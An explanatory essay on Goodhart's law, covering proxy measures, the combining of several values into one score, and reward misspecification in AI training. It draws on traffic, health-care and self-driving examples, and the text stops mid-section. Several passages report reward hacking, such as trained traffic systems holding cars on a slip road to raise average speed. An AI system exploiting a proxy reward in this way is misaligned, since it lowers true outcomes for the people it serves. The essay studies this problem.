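# Goodhart's law and optimising a single proxy when several values matter

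## What Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to represent once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply. People have since applied it to school tests, hospital waiting times, public spending and the training of AI systems.

One case of Goodhart's law arises when people care about several things but give an optimiser only one number to improve. For example, a city might put a computer system in charge of its traffic lights, speed limits and road layout, and tell it to cut average travel time. Residents do want shorter journeys, but they also want safe roads, quiet streets, clean air and a way to get about on foot, none of which the instruction mentions.

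Average travel time is the *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what the residents want. Their *true utility* would be a function that gives each state of the whole city a single score reflecting everything they care about. Nobody has such a function for a real city, and people dispute whether one exists, but the problem is hard to state without assuming one for now. Speed, safety, quiet, clean air and access on foot are *attributes*, meaning features of the world that matter to someone. The last four are *omitted attributes*, because they count in true utility but the proxy doesn't measure them.

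The proxy doesn't even capture speed well. An average over completed trips goes down if long trips become so unpleasant that people stop making them. If the sensors only count vehicles, a pedestrian's four-minute wait at a crossing doesn't affect the average.

How much this matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely the optimiser searches for states that score well on the proxy. If the system compares a few timing plans for a dozen junctions and keeps the best, the pressure is light and probably does the city good, since better-timed lights save minutes and cut the fumes from idling engines. If it instead searches millions of combinations of signals, speed limits, one-way streets and crossings, it soon runs out of easy savings and is left with plans that remove crossings or send lorries past bedrooms.

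*Don't over-optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar invented example in which Bob tries to plan the fastest possible journey for Alice. He gets it down to 57 minutes by having the driver speed to the helipad. He expects to get under 55 by landing the helicopter on the nearest open land, with or without permission. By the end he is considering a private jet that takes off from the street outside, and a skydiving instructor who jumps with Alice onto the hotel roof. Each plan is faster than the last but worse for Alice, because Bob measures only the journey time.

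### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The original law came out of a policy failure. The British authorities changed how they managed money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other countries had similar trouble. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and targeted the money supply as a more manageable intermediate step. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

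Selection alone would produce some of that, because the count that looks steadiest in past data owes part of its record to luck, which doesn't last. But the end of that luck should only bring the chosen count back to the level of the others, and Goodhart observed that it did worse than they did. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 don't obviously explain the difference either, since they hit every count at once. McIntyre (2000) gives a more plausible explanation in a short web note on the law, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If the authorities squeeze one kind of money, business can move into something that the official count leaves out.

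Goodhart generalised the point at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is not a coincidence. But if a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. This can happen without anyone cheating or the birth rate rising, but restricting ring sales doesn't give the government the control over births that it expected.

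Economists more often cite Robert Lucas for this idea. The Lucas critique, published in 1976, is that statistical relationships estimated under one policy can't be trusted to predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Steele reads Lucas as less pessimistic than Goodhart, because Lucas still allows for forecasts based on a model of how rational people will react. Goodhart thinks his law is broader because it also applies to the authorities who set the target. They have a reason to show that they met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

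Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a related conclusion at about the same time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his statement and note that it arguably has the better claim to priority. Campbell said that the more people base social decisions on a quantitative indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. His example was the school achievement test. He thought that a test may be a good indicator of what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good indicator and the teaching gets worse too. Goodhart's sentence does not mention this harm to the activity being measured.

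The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities. She was tightening a line from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without dishonesty, and even if the students have learned more than their predecessors. Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Goodhart's formulation did not use the word "gaming" either, although many people now take the law to be about gaming.

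The traffic case shows how the three statements differ. Suppose that, before the new system arrived, districts with short travel times also tended to have clean air and few crashes. Goodhart's statement holds if that correlation vanishes once the system starts pushing travel time down. Strathern's holds if the council can no longer use travel times to tell which districts have good streets. Campbell's further requires that the traffic department start recording trips in whatever way makes the figure look better, and neglect the crossings because no one is judging it on them. Only Campbell's version entails that something other than the measurement got worse.

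None of these began as a tested theory. Goodhart calls his remark "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He told an interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for it than for hundreds of more serious academic articles. Campbell took his own evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal. Manheim and Garrabrant seem right to think that later writers have stretched Goodhart's phrase so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

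### A weak claim and a strong one

The most important ambiguity is how much damage the law predicts. On a weak reading, maximising a proxy does less good than maximising the real goal. On a strong reading, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing would.

The weak claim is close to a tautology. If *a* is the state of the world that maximises the proxy U, and *b* is the state that maximises true utility V, then by definition V(*a*) can't be greater than V(*b*). The only substantive assumption is that *a* and *b* differ in value, and for any proxy simple enough to be practical they almost certainly do. The city uses travel time because it can't compute V, so it gains little from a warning that computing V would have been better.

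The strong claim compares *a* with the state that the city started in, and asserts that V(*a*) is lower. A fall in true utility caused by optimising a proxy is a *proxy failure*, and whether one occurs depends on the particular U and V. Suppose the average trip takes 45 minutes, and let *x* be the number of minutes that the system cuts from it. The proxy is U = *x*. Let true utility be V = *x* − *x*²/20, which puts the city's starting point at zero. These numbers are invented, but the shape is the one people usually have in mind:

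| Minutes cut (*x*) | Proxy U | True utility V | Mirror image V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | −15 | 75 |

The first minute raises true utility by nearly as much as it raises the proxy. True utility peaks at ten minutes, returns to its starting value at twenty, and is well below zero at thirty.

The last column shows why this needs an argument. Its utility function, V′ = 2U − V, differs from the proxy by as much as V does, but in the opposite direction. For residents with those values, the proxy would understate the benefits, and pushing harder would keep helping. The same construction works for any U and V, so for every pair in which optimising the proxy gives less value than expected, there is another in which it gives more. After one minute of savings, the two cities would be hard to tell apart. Some proxies can't fail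 in this way. If U ranks every state of the world in the same order as V, as the logarithm of V would, then whatever maximises one maximises the other.

The existence of V′ doesn't make it as likely as V. People who hold the strong claim usually think that human values look like V because they involve many attributes that compete for the same limited resources. That may well be true, but it is a claim about human values, and it doesn't follow from the definition of a proxy or from the fact that a proxy and its goal diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways they can diverge (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and in their simplest model of the regressional case, selecting on the proxy still achieves more of the goal than not selecting at all.

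The technical literature defines "weak" and "strong" differently from this section. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Even their weak version goes beyond the near-tautology above, since "useless" means that extra effort achieves nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also has a strong regime, in which further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal. In the table above, that describes everything past ten minutes. But a city that stopped at fifteen minutes would still be better off than when it started (V is 3.75 there), so it would have overshot without meeting the strong claim as defined here. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) is much stricter, and its summary table reserves "strong" for cases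 in which the expected value of the goal heads towards its minimum. A proof of one of these results doesn't necessarily prove the others.

### Why AI training makes the problem acute

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number for what it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. The rule that supplies the number is the *reward function*. The city could train its traffic system this way, rewarding it for each minute it takes off the average trip.

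For many tasks, no one can write the rule down. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of optimising how helpful or factually accurate a language model's answers are, which people can judge only by checking carefully. Checking every answer in training this way would be too slow and expensive, so the company trained a second model to predict human preferences and used its predictions as the reward. A reward function learned from human judgements is called a *reward model*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a reward model is also a proxy. A system that optimises too aggressively against it may find answers that score highly but that people don't prefer.

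The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem in terms close to the two claims above. A reward is *misspecified* if it doesn't rank possible outputs in the same order as the true objective. Almost every reward is misspecified in this sense, but many are still useful. *Reward hacking* is more serious. The survey, following Skalse and colleagues, describes it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective.

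Training can be expected to lead from the first condition to the second. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that Goodhart effects matter more as more optimisation power is applied to the proxy, and a training run can try far more options than any planning department. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds that reinforcement-learning agents can exploit even small imperfections in a reward. A human engineer told to cut travel time will also know to leave the crossing outside the school alone, whereas a system that learns only from the reward lacks that background knowledge. A system that starts out as a language model has read a great deal about schools and crossings, but if the reward ignores crossings, training on that reward gives it no reason to act on what it has read.

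Early results can be misleading too. According to the survey, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality at the start of training, but the proxy breaks down later, when the system produces kinds of output unlike those the proxy was built on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, says more generally that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail abruptly under strong optimisation. If the city tested its traffic system on a handful of junctions for a month, it could see shorter trips, cleaner air and no complaints, and still learn very little about what the system would do with the whole road network.

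## Choosing a proxy and reducing several values to one number

The city in the traffic example chose average travel time because its road sensors already produced the figure, a new reading came in every evening, and the engineers knew how to reduce it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes designers of reward functions making a similar choice. Real tasks involve many conflicting wishes, so designers settle for a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise than the true goal.

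Often a value takes too much work to measure directly. To learn whether its recommendations leave people better off, a video site would have to keep asking them and rely on honest answers. It already counts clicks and hours watched, so it may use those as a proxy instead.

Designers also use whatever data has already been collected for another purpose. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes a study of medical records in which some of the strongest predictors of a future stroke were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records included a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

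People also choose proxies because they need quick feedback. Thomas points out that a company can measure click rates and quarterly earnings far more easily than the slow loss of its users' trust. In the city, a dozen junctions may take years to produce enough crashes to compare two timing plans, while travel times can show a difference within days. The need for quick feedback is stronger in reinforcement learning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of the value of a drive comes at its end, when the passenger arrives or doesn't. If the drive lasts an hour, it is hard to work out which turns of the wheel contributed to the outcome, so designers are tempted to reward something at every step.

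### Four kinds of gap between proxy and goal

The simplest gap arises when a proxy scores only some of the attributes that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth calls this a *subset proxy* and attributes such proxies to the limits of measurement. The city's average travel time is an example.

A proxy can also include every attribute that matters but weight them wrongly. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that cares about commute time and acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. If the designer gives acceleration too little weight, the system will burn too much fuel to shorten commutes. Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem. Neth describes someone who has no idea how much *x* and *y* matter and so maximises *x* + *y*, which amounts to guessing that they matter equally.

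In other cases a different quantity stands in for the concept. A city might use average vehicle speed in place of commute time, for example, but average speed can rise while some people's commutes get longer. Suppose 90 cars are doing 100 km/h on a main road while ten wait on a slip road. If the traffic system holds the ten where they are, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it lets them merge and everyone slows to 80 km/h, the average is 80. A system that maximises average speed would therefore keep the slip road shut, and the ten people waiting there would never get home. Pan and colleagues trained traffic systems that learned to do almost exactly this. A stand-in may even share no attribute with the goal, as when wedding-ring sales are used to predict births.

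A proxy can measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that can't afford sensors on every road may monitor only the highways, and a system that optimises highway speeds can then push congestion onto side streets.

The boundaries between these errors are not sharp. Pan and colleagues have no separate class for omission, and they classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as a wrong quantity. The distinctions are still useful because each error needs a different fix. An omitted attribute needs a new measurement, an attribute measured too narrowly needs more sensors, and a wrong weight needs a judgement about what matters more but no new data.

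### Health spending in place of health need

The best-documented case of one quantity standing in for another is a commercial program that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Outsiders can rarely inspect them, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the program's inputs, its scores and data on what later happened to the patients.

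The researchers studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Each patient received a risk score every year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers then compared Black and White patients with the same score, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs to assess how ill they were. If the score tracked need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill.

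At the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 active chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3 per cent. The researchers also simulated a fairer cut-off. NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation, explains that they replaced healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

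The program had learned to predict cost, and cost rises less steeply with illness for Black patients because they have less access to care. On average in the sample, unadjusted for other factors, Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency ones. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black and White patients who cost the same had different needs, and more of the spending on Black patients went on care such as emergency treatment for complications of diabetes.

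By some measures of predictive accuracy, cost looked like an effective proxy for health, so a designer who ran only the usual checks would have found little wrong. Cost was also a proxy for another proxy, need. The hospitals wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so they assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most, and the program used cost to stand for need. The study tested only whether cost was a good proxy for need.

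The researchers worked with the program's maker on a version that predicted a mixture of future costs and flare-ups of chronic illness, and the gap between Black and White patients shrank by more than 80 per cent. But someone still had to decide how to combine the two measures.

### Six ways to combine measures

Combining several measures into one number is called *scalarisation*. Suppose the city scores three traffic plans from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety:

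- Fast scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, or (10, 0).
- Safe scores (0, 10).
- Mixed scores (4, 4).

Fast is quicker than Mixed but more dangerous, and Safe is safer than Mixed but slower. All three are therefore on the *Pareto front*, the set of options from which the city can't gain on one attribute without losing on another.

Any rule that picks one of them implies a rate of exchange between speed and safety, whether or not the designer thought about it. The table gives this rate for six common rules, as the amount of safety the city may give up for one more point of speed.

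| Rule | Safety the city may give up for one point of speed | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (weight *w* on speed, 1 − *w* on safety) | *w*/(1 − *w*) points, everywhere | Fast if *w* is above ½, Safe if below |
| Money | Price of a speed point divided by price of a safety point | Fast or Safe |
| Minimum of 3 for safety, then the most speed | Any amount down to 3, then none | Mixed |
| Strict priority to safety | None | Safe |
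| Product of the scores | Current safety score divided by current speed score | Mixed |
| Reward model learned from comparisons | Whatever the raters' choices imply | Depends on the raters |

The weighted sum is the usual choice, but it can never select Mixed, whatever the weighting. Fast scores 10*w*, Safe scores 10(1 − *w*), and Mixed scores 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which is always 4. Since *w* and 1 − *w* add up to one, at least one of them is ½ or more, so either Fast or Safe always scores at least 5.

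On a graph of speed against safety, Mixed lies on the side nearer the origin of the straight line that joins Fast to Safe. Choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a ruler outwards across the graph, at an angle set by the weights, and keeping the last plan it touches. That plan is Fast or Safe at any angle. If Mixed improved to (6, 6), it would lie beyond the line and have the highest weighted sum for weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

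Defenders of the weighted sum can reasonably reply that if the city tosses a coin between Fast and Safe, the average result is (5, 5), which beats Mixed on both speed and safety. A city that can alternate the two plans weekly and cares only about long-run averages loses nothing by ignoring Mixed.

Whether the reply works depends on when the averaging happens. Suppose a city judges by the product of the two scores. If it averages the scores first and then multiplies, the coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25 and beats Mixed, which scores 16. If it multiplies first, the toss scores zero, because Fast and Safe both have a product of zero. Averaging first seems reasonable for minutes lost in traffic, where a good week roughly makes up for a bad one. It seems much less reasonable for a road layout that the city will build only once, because residents will live with either Fast or Safe, never with (5, 5).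 A quiet week under Safe also does nothing for a cyclist hit by a lorry during a week of Fast.

The product selects Mixed because its exchange rate between speed and safety varies with the scores. At (8, 2), where safety is scarce, the city may give up only a quarter of a point of safety for another point of speed, while at (2, 8) it may give up four. These rates are exact only for small changes. A score of zero on either attribute makes the product zero, which eliminates Fast and Safe.

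A minimum for safety also selects Mixed here, but this depends on where the minimum is set. Raising it from 3 to 5 rules out Mixed and leaves the city with Safe, which offers no speed. Safety above the minimum doesn't affect the choice unless the designer has made it a tie-breaker. If no plan meets the minimum, the designer needs another rule.

Strict priority is harsher still, because if safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, the city must choose Safe at (0, 10) even over a plan at (10, 9.99). Real plans almost never tie exactly on safety, so speed would hardly ever count. When both attributes vary continuously, no single real-valued score can rank all plans by strict priority. If the attributes take only whole-number values from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with a weight of 11 on safety and 1 on speed gives the correct ranking.

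The remaining method uses raters' choices to set the exchange rate between values. People compare two outcomes at a time, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the learned score. Suppose one plan saves two minutes a trip but causes one extra crash a week, and the raters split evenly between that plan and the status quo. The model will score the two alike, so one extra crash a week will offset a saving of two minutes a trip. If the raters saw no crash figures, the model will give crashes roughly zero weight.

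The formula also measures how much raters agree, rather than how important the difference is. If 99 in 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the formula puts the two answers 4.6 points apart. If 60 in 100 prefer the safer of two traffic plans, it puts the plans 0.4 points apart. The spelling mistake then counts for eleven times as much as the difference in safety, even if no rater thinks it matters more.

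Knox and colleagues explain that earlier methods of learning a reward mostly assumed it was a weighted sum of attributes the designer had listed in advance, and learned only the weights. A neural network can learn a reward without such a list. But the researchers see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility function, which nobody knows for a task like driving.

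### Putting a price on time and risk

When governments reduce several values to one number, they usually use money. If every attribute has a price, the designer can add up the prices without choosing any further weights. Knox and colleagues suggest this approach for self-driving cars, and say they were somewhat surprised by how many outcomes of driving already have a price.

The best-known price is the *value of a statistical life*, which is a price for small changes in risk, not for any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this $14.2 million figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. It used $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. The rise reflects higher prices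 and real incomes, so it isn't evidence that officials care more about safety than they did.

Travel time has official prices too. The US Department of Transportation (2025) sets them out in guidance, and the latest version took effect on 25 August 2025. The guidance uses income data that the department can update every year, and gives separate values for time spent walking or waiting and for the time of truck drivers and people in private aircraft.

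Dividing the price of a statistical life by the price of an hour gives the exchange rate between deaths and travel time. At an illustrative $20 an hour, one statistical life is worth 710,000 hours, or about 81 years in traffic. A scheme that saves one minute on each of a city's million daily trips saves about 16,700 hours a day, worth some $333,000. At these prices, the scheme is worth having as long as it causes fewer than one extra death every 43 days.

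Many people will recoil from that sentence, and some philosophers deny that minutes and lives can be compared on any common scale. The case for the method is that a department's choice between road schemes will imply a rate anyway, and publishing the rate at least lets critics challenge it. The method still leaves out whatever nobody has priced. Knox and colleagues find even lawful driving hard to value, because the penalties for breaking the law include fines, hours in court and sometimes time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another.

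### Units and zero points

The effect of a weight depends on the unit of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose the city's score loses one point for each minute of the average trip and ten points for each weekly crash. A plan that saves two minutes and adds a crash gains 2 points and loses 10, so the city rejects it. If an engineer then starts recording travel time in seconds but leaves the weights alone, the same plan gains 120 points and loses 10, so the city accepts it. The engineer has made time sixty times as important relative to crashes without considering crashes at all. Dividing the weight on time by 60 corrects the error, provided someone notices it.

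The product doesn't have this problem, because converting minutes saved to seconds saved multiplies every plan's score by 60 and doesn't change their order. But the product's ranking can change if the zero point moves. If the city's scales ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, Fast would be (20, 10) and Safe (10, 20), each with a product of 200. Mixed would be (14, 14) and would lose with a product of 196. A weighted sum would rank the plans exactly as before. A designer who multiplies scores should therefore make sure that zero has a real meaning on each scale, such as no safety at all.

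A common way to remove units is to *normalise*, which means dividing each measure by how much it varies across the options. The exchange rate between measures then depends on which options are on the list. If someone adds a plan that is far more dangerous than the others, the spread in crashes widens, each crash counts for less, and the ranking of the other plans can change.

### Weighting several rewards in language-model training

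Companies that train language models now routinely face these problems because they want answers that are correct, short and in the right format. A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the average total for the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer.

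Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. In an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, the first answer earns neither reward. If the second earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the improvement. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales across the whole batch of questions. Before that last step, the second answer's advantage is 0.71 if it earns one reward and 1.41 if it earns both.

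This helped modestly in their tests. They trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. With GDPO, 80.7 per cent of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3 per cent with GRPO, and its average accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent. A simpler fix, keeping the sum but skipping the division by the standard deviation, produced no correctly formatted outputs. Later papers have also used GDPO, including *APE* (2026), for writing prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for answering questions with a search engine.

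Normalising each score separately also sets an exchange rate between them, as the formula shows. Suppose the model gives 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 are short enough. After normalisation, passing and failing scores differ by about 1.9 for correctness and 4 for length. Even with equal weights, being too long therefore lowers an answer's total score about twice as much as being wrong, only because fewer answers in the group were too long than were wrong. On another question, the ratio could be reversed.

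Weights can also have less effect than the designer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To see whether a lower weight on length would make the model put correctness first, they cut that weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. They argue that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model pursues the length reward almost regardless of its weight.

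Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. On AIME, the model started at 55.4 per cent accuracy, with 85.6 per cent of its answers over the limit. The plain sum of rewards with GDPO cut the over-long answers to 0.2 per cent but also lowered accuracy to 53.1 per cent. With the conditional reward, accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent and 12.3 per cent of answers ran over. The conditional reward is a minimum of the kind in the table, with correctness as the requirement and brevity as a bonus. Lowering the weight on length also now steadily loosened the limit. GDPO's inventors ran these tests themselves, on models far smaller than the leading ones, and on MATH, an easier problem set, the conditional reward left GDPO's accuracy unchanged at 93.9 per cent. Still, the results suggest that a list of weights is not a reliable guide to a designer's priorities.

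### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues worked backwards from finished reward functions to the priorities they implied. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues.

The researchers begin by listing eight attributes of a drive: progress towards the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from nearby cyclists to the climate. Even progress is hard to score. If a car earns credit for each fraction of the route it covers, a taxi service that always drops people off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much rather use the second.

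In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward went beyond outcomes like these and included points for driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or not changing lanes. Another two papers were arguable cases. These habits usually go along with good driving, and rewarding them gives the learning system feedback at every moment. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

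Knox and colleagues distinguish saving fuel, which people really want, from lane-centring, which nobody wants for its own sake. A reward for saving fuel could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the weights are right, the system will give up safety for fuel only when the exchange is worth it, so overall utility can't fall. With lane-centring, a system can earn more points while the drive as a whole gets worse. This argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the weights being right.

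To check the weights, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and the car that crashes scored higher on seven of those nine.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. According to the audit, its reward added one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A car that drove 500 metres and then wrecked itself earned about 500 points, while a parked car earned none. The size of the penalty also depended on the units. On a damage scale that ran to a million, the same weight would have subtracted 20 points for a wreck, which is still far less than the car gained by driving 500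 metres.

The other two rewards got the order right, so the researchers gave them a harder test. They looked for the *indifference point*, the mix of successes and crashes at which driving scores exactly as well as staying parked. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, it solves

G(parked) = *p* × G(success) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. For one system, which drove through crowds, the totals were −120 for staying parked, −31.42 for a success and −515.71 for a crash. That gives *p* = 0.96, or about 25 successful trips for each crash. The trips were only 40 metres long, so the reward favoured driving over staying parked as long as the car went more than 1.02 km between collisions. For the other system, which crossed junctions, the figure was 0.11 km.

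For comparison, the researchers estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between police-reported collisions. All nine rewards allowed more frequent crashes than that. Even under the strictest, which had a threshold of 1.02 km, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still count as acceptable.

The comparison is rough. The researchers had to guess some trip lengths and speeds, and one of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing game. Trips that consist entirely of a junction or a bend are also more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving. Correcting for these problems is very unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

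A designer might defend a low penalty for crashing by pointing out that beginners crash a lot. If the penalty is too high, a system that still drives badly will correctly learn that its best move is to stay put, and it will never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but object to leaving the penalty low, since the value of avoiding a crash doesn't depend on how well the car can drive. They would instead start the system off with better driving skills, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves.

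The way designers set the weights probably explains much of this. Knox and colleagues heard from the designers of eight of the rewards. In all eight cases, the designers had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This process didn't require them to ask how many kilometres a collision was worth. It also ties the weights to the algorithm and length of training they used, so the same reward may produce quite different driving after a longer run.

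## Whether every value can be traded against every other

Better weights would help only if right weights exist, which anyone using a single score assumes. Any two numbers can be compared, so a city that scores its plans can rank any two of them. Under a weighted sum, enough of one good also makes up for a loss of another. Some philosophers deny that plans can always be ranked or losses always made up in this way. They think certain values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no common scale.

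### The axioms behind a single number

The usual defence of a single score is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person's preferences among gambles, such as a 90 per cent chance of one traffic plan and a 10 per cent chance of another. If those preferences obey four rules, or *axioms*, then some utility function gives every outcome a number, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the axioms with fruit and chocolate. For a city they come to this:

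- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the city prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a judgement, but having no view doesn't.
- **Transitivity.** If the city prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If the city prefers a road to a park, it also prefers a coin toss between the road and a tram to a coin toss between the park and the tram.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

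The first assumption, that the city can rank any two plans, is completeness. Much of the second comes from continuity. Suppose a plan would probably shorten the commute but might instead leave it unchanged and cause one death. Continuity requires the city to prefer this plan to the present commute if the chance of the death is small enough. A city that gives strict priority to safety would refuse however small the chance, so it violates continuity. Giving safety a weight of 11 imitated strict priority for whole-number scores, but this fails once there is risk, because a sure gain of ten points of speed outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing a point of safety, which lowers the expected score by only 0.11.

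Continuity is weaker than the claim that enough of one good makes up for any loss of another. Suppose a death subtracts 100 points, while saving people minutes adds at most one point, however many minutes are saved. No saving makes up for a certain death, but a large one makes up for a 1 in 200 chance of a death. The axioms therefore allow some forms of what philosophers call *trumping*. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) gives the example that no amount of chocolate could outrank the use of one's limbs.

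### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument against completeness uses two options and a slightly better version of one of them. Suppose a district can carry out only one of two schemes. One, called Road, widens the main route and takes eight minutes off a trip across town. The other, called Quiet, closes the route to through traffic so that people can sleep with their windows open.

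1. After careful thought, the council finds that neither scheme is better than the other.
2. An engineer finds a way to save five more seconds under Road. This new scheme, Road+, is better than Road.
3. Road+ is still not better than Quiet, because five seconds don't settle the matter.
4. If Road and Quiet had been equally good, anything better than Road would also have been better than Quiet. So they were not equally good.

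No assignment of numbers fits these verdicts. If Road and Quiet had the same score, Road+ would have to beat both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, traces hints of the argument to 1954. It also gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

Choosing between speed and quiet is hard only when each scheme has substantial advantages. The difference in kind between the two values isn't enough to make the choice hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that people can easily choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The council would likewise choose a silent district over saving one second.

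### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

One response is that either one scheme is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody knows which. This must be partly true of real roads, since councils rarely know how many people the lorries wake, and a survey might settle some cases that looked impossible to decide.

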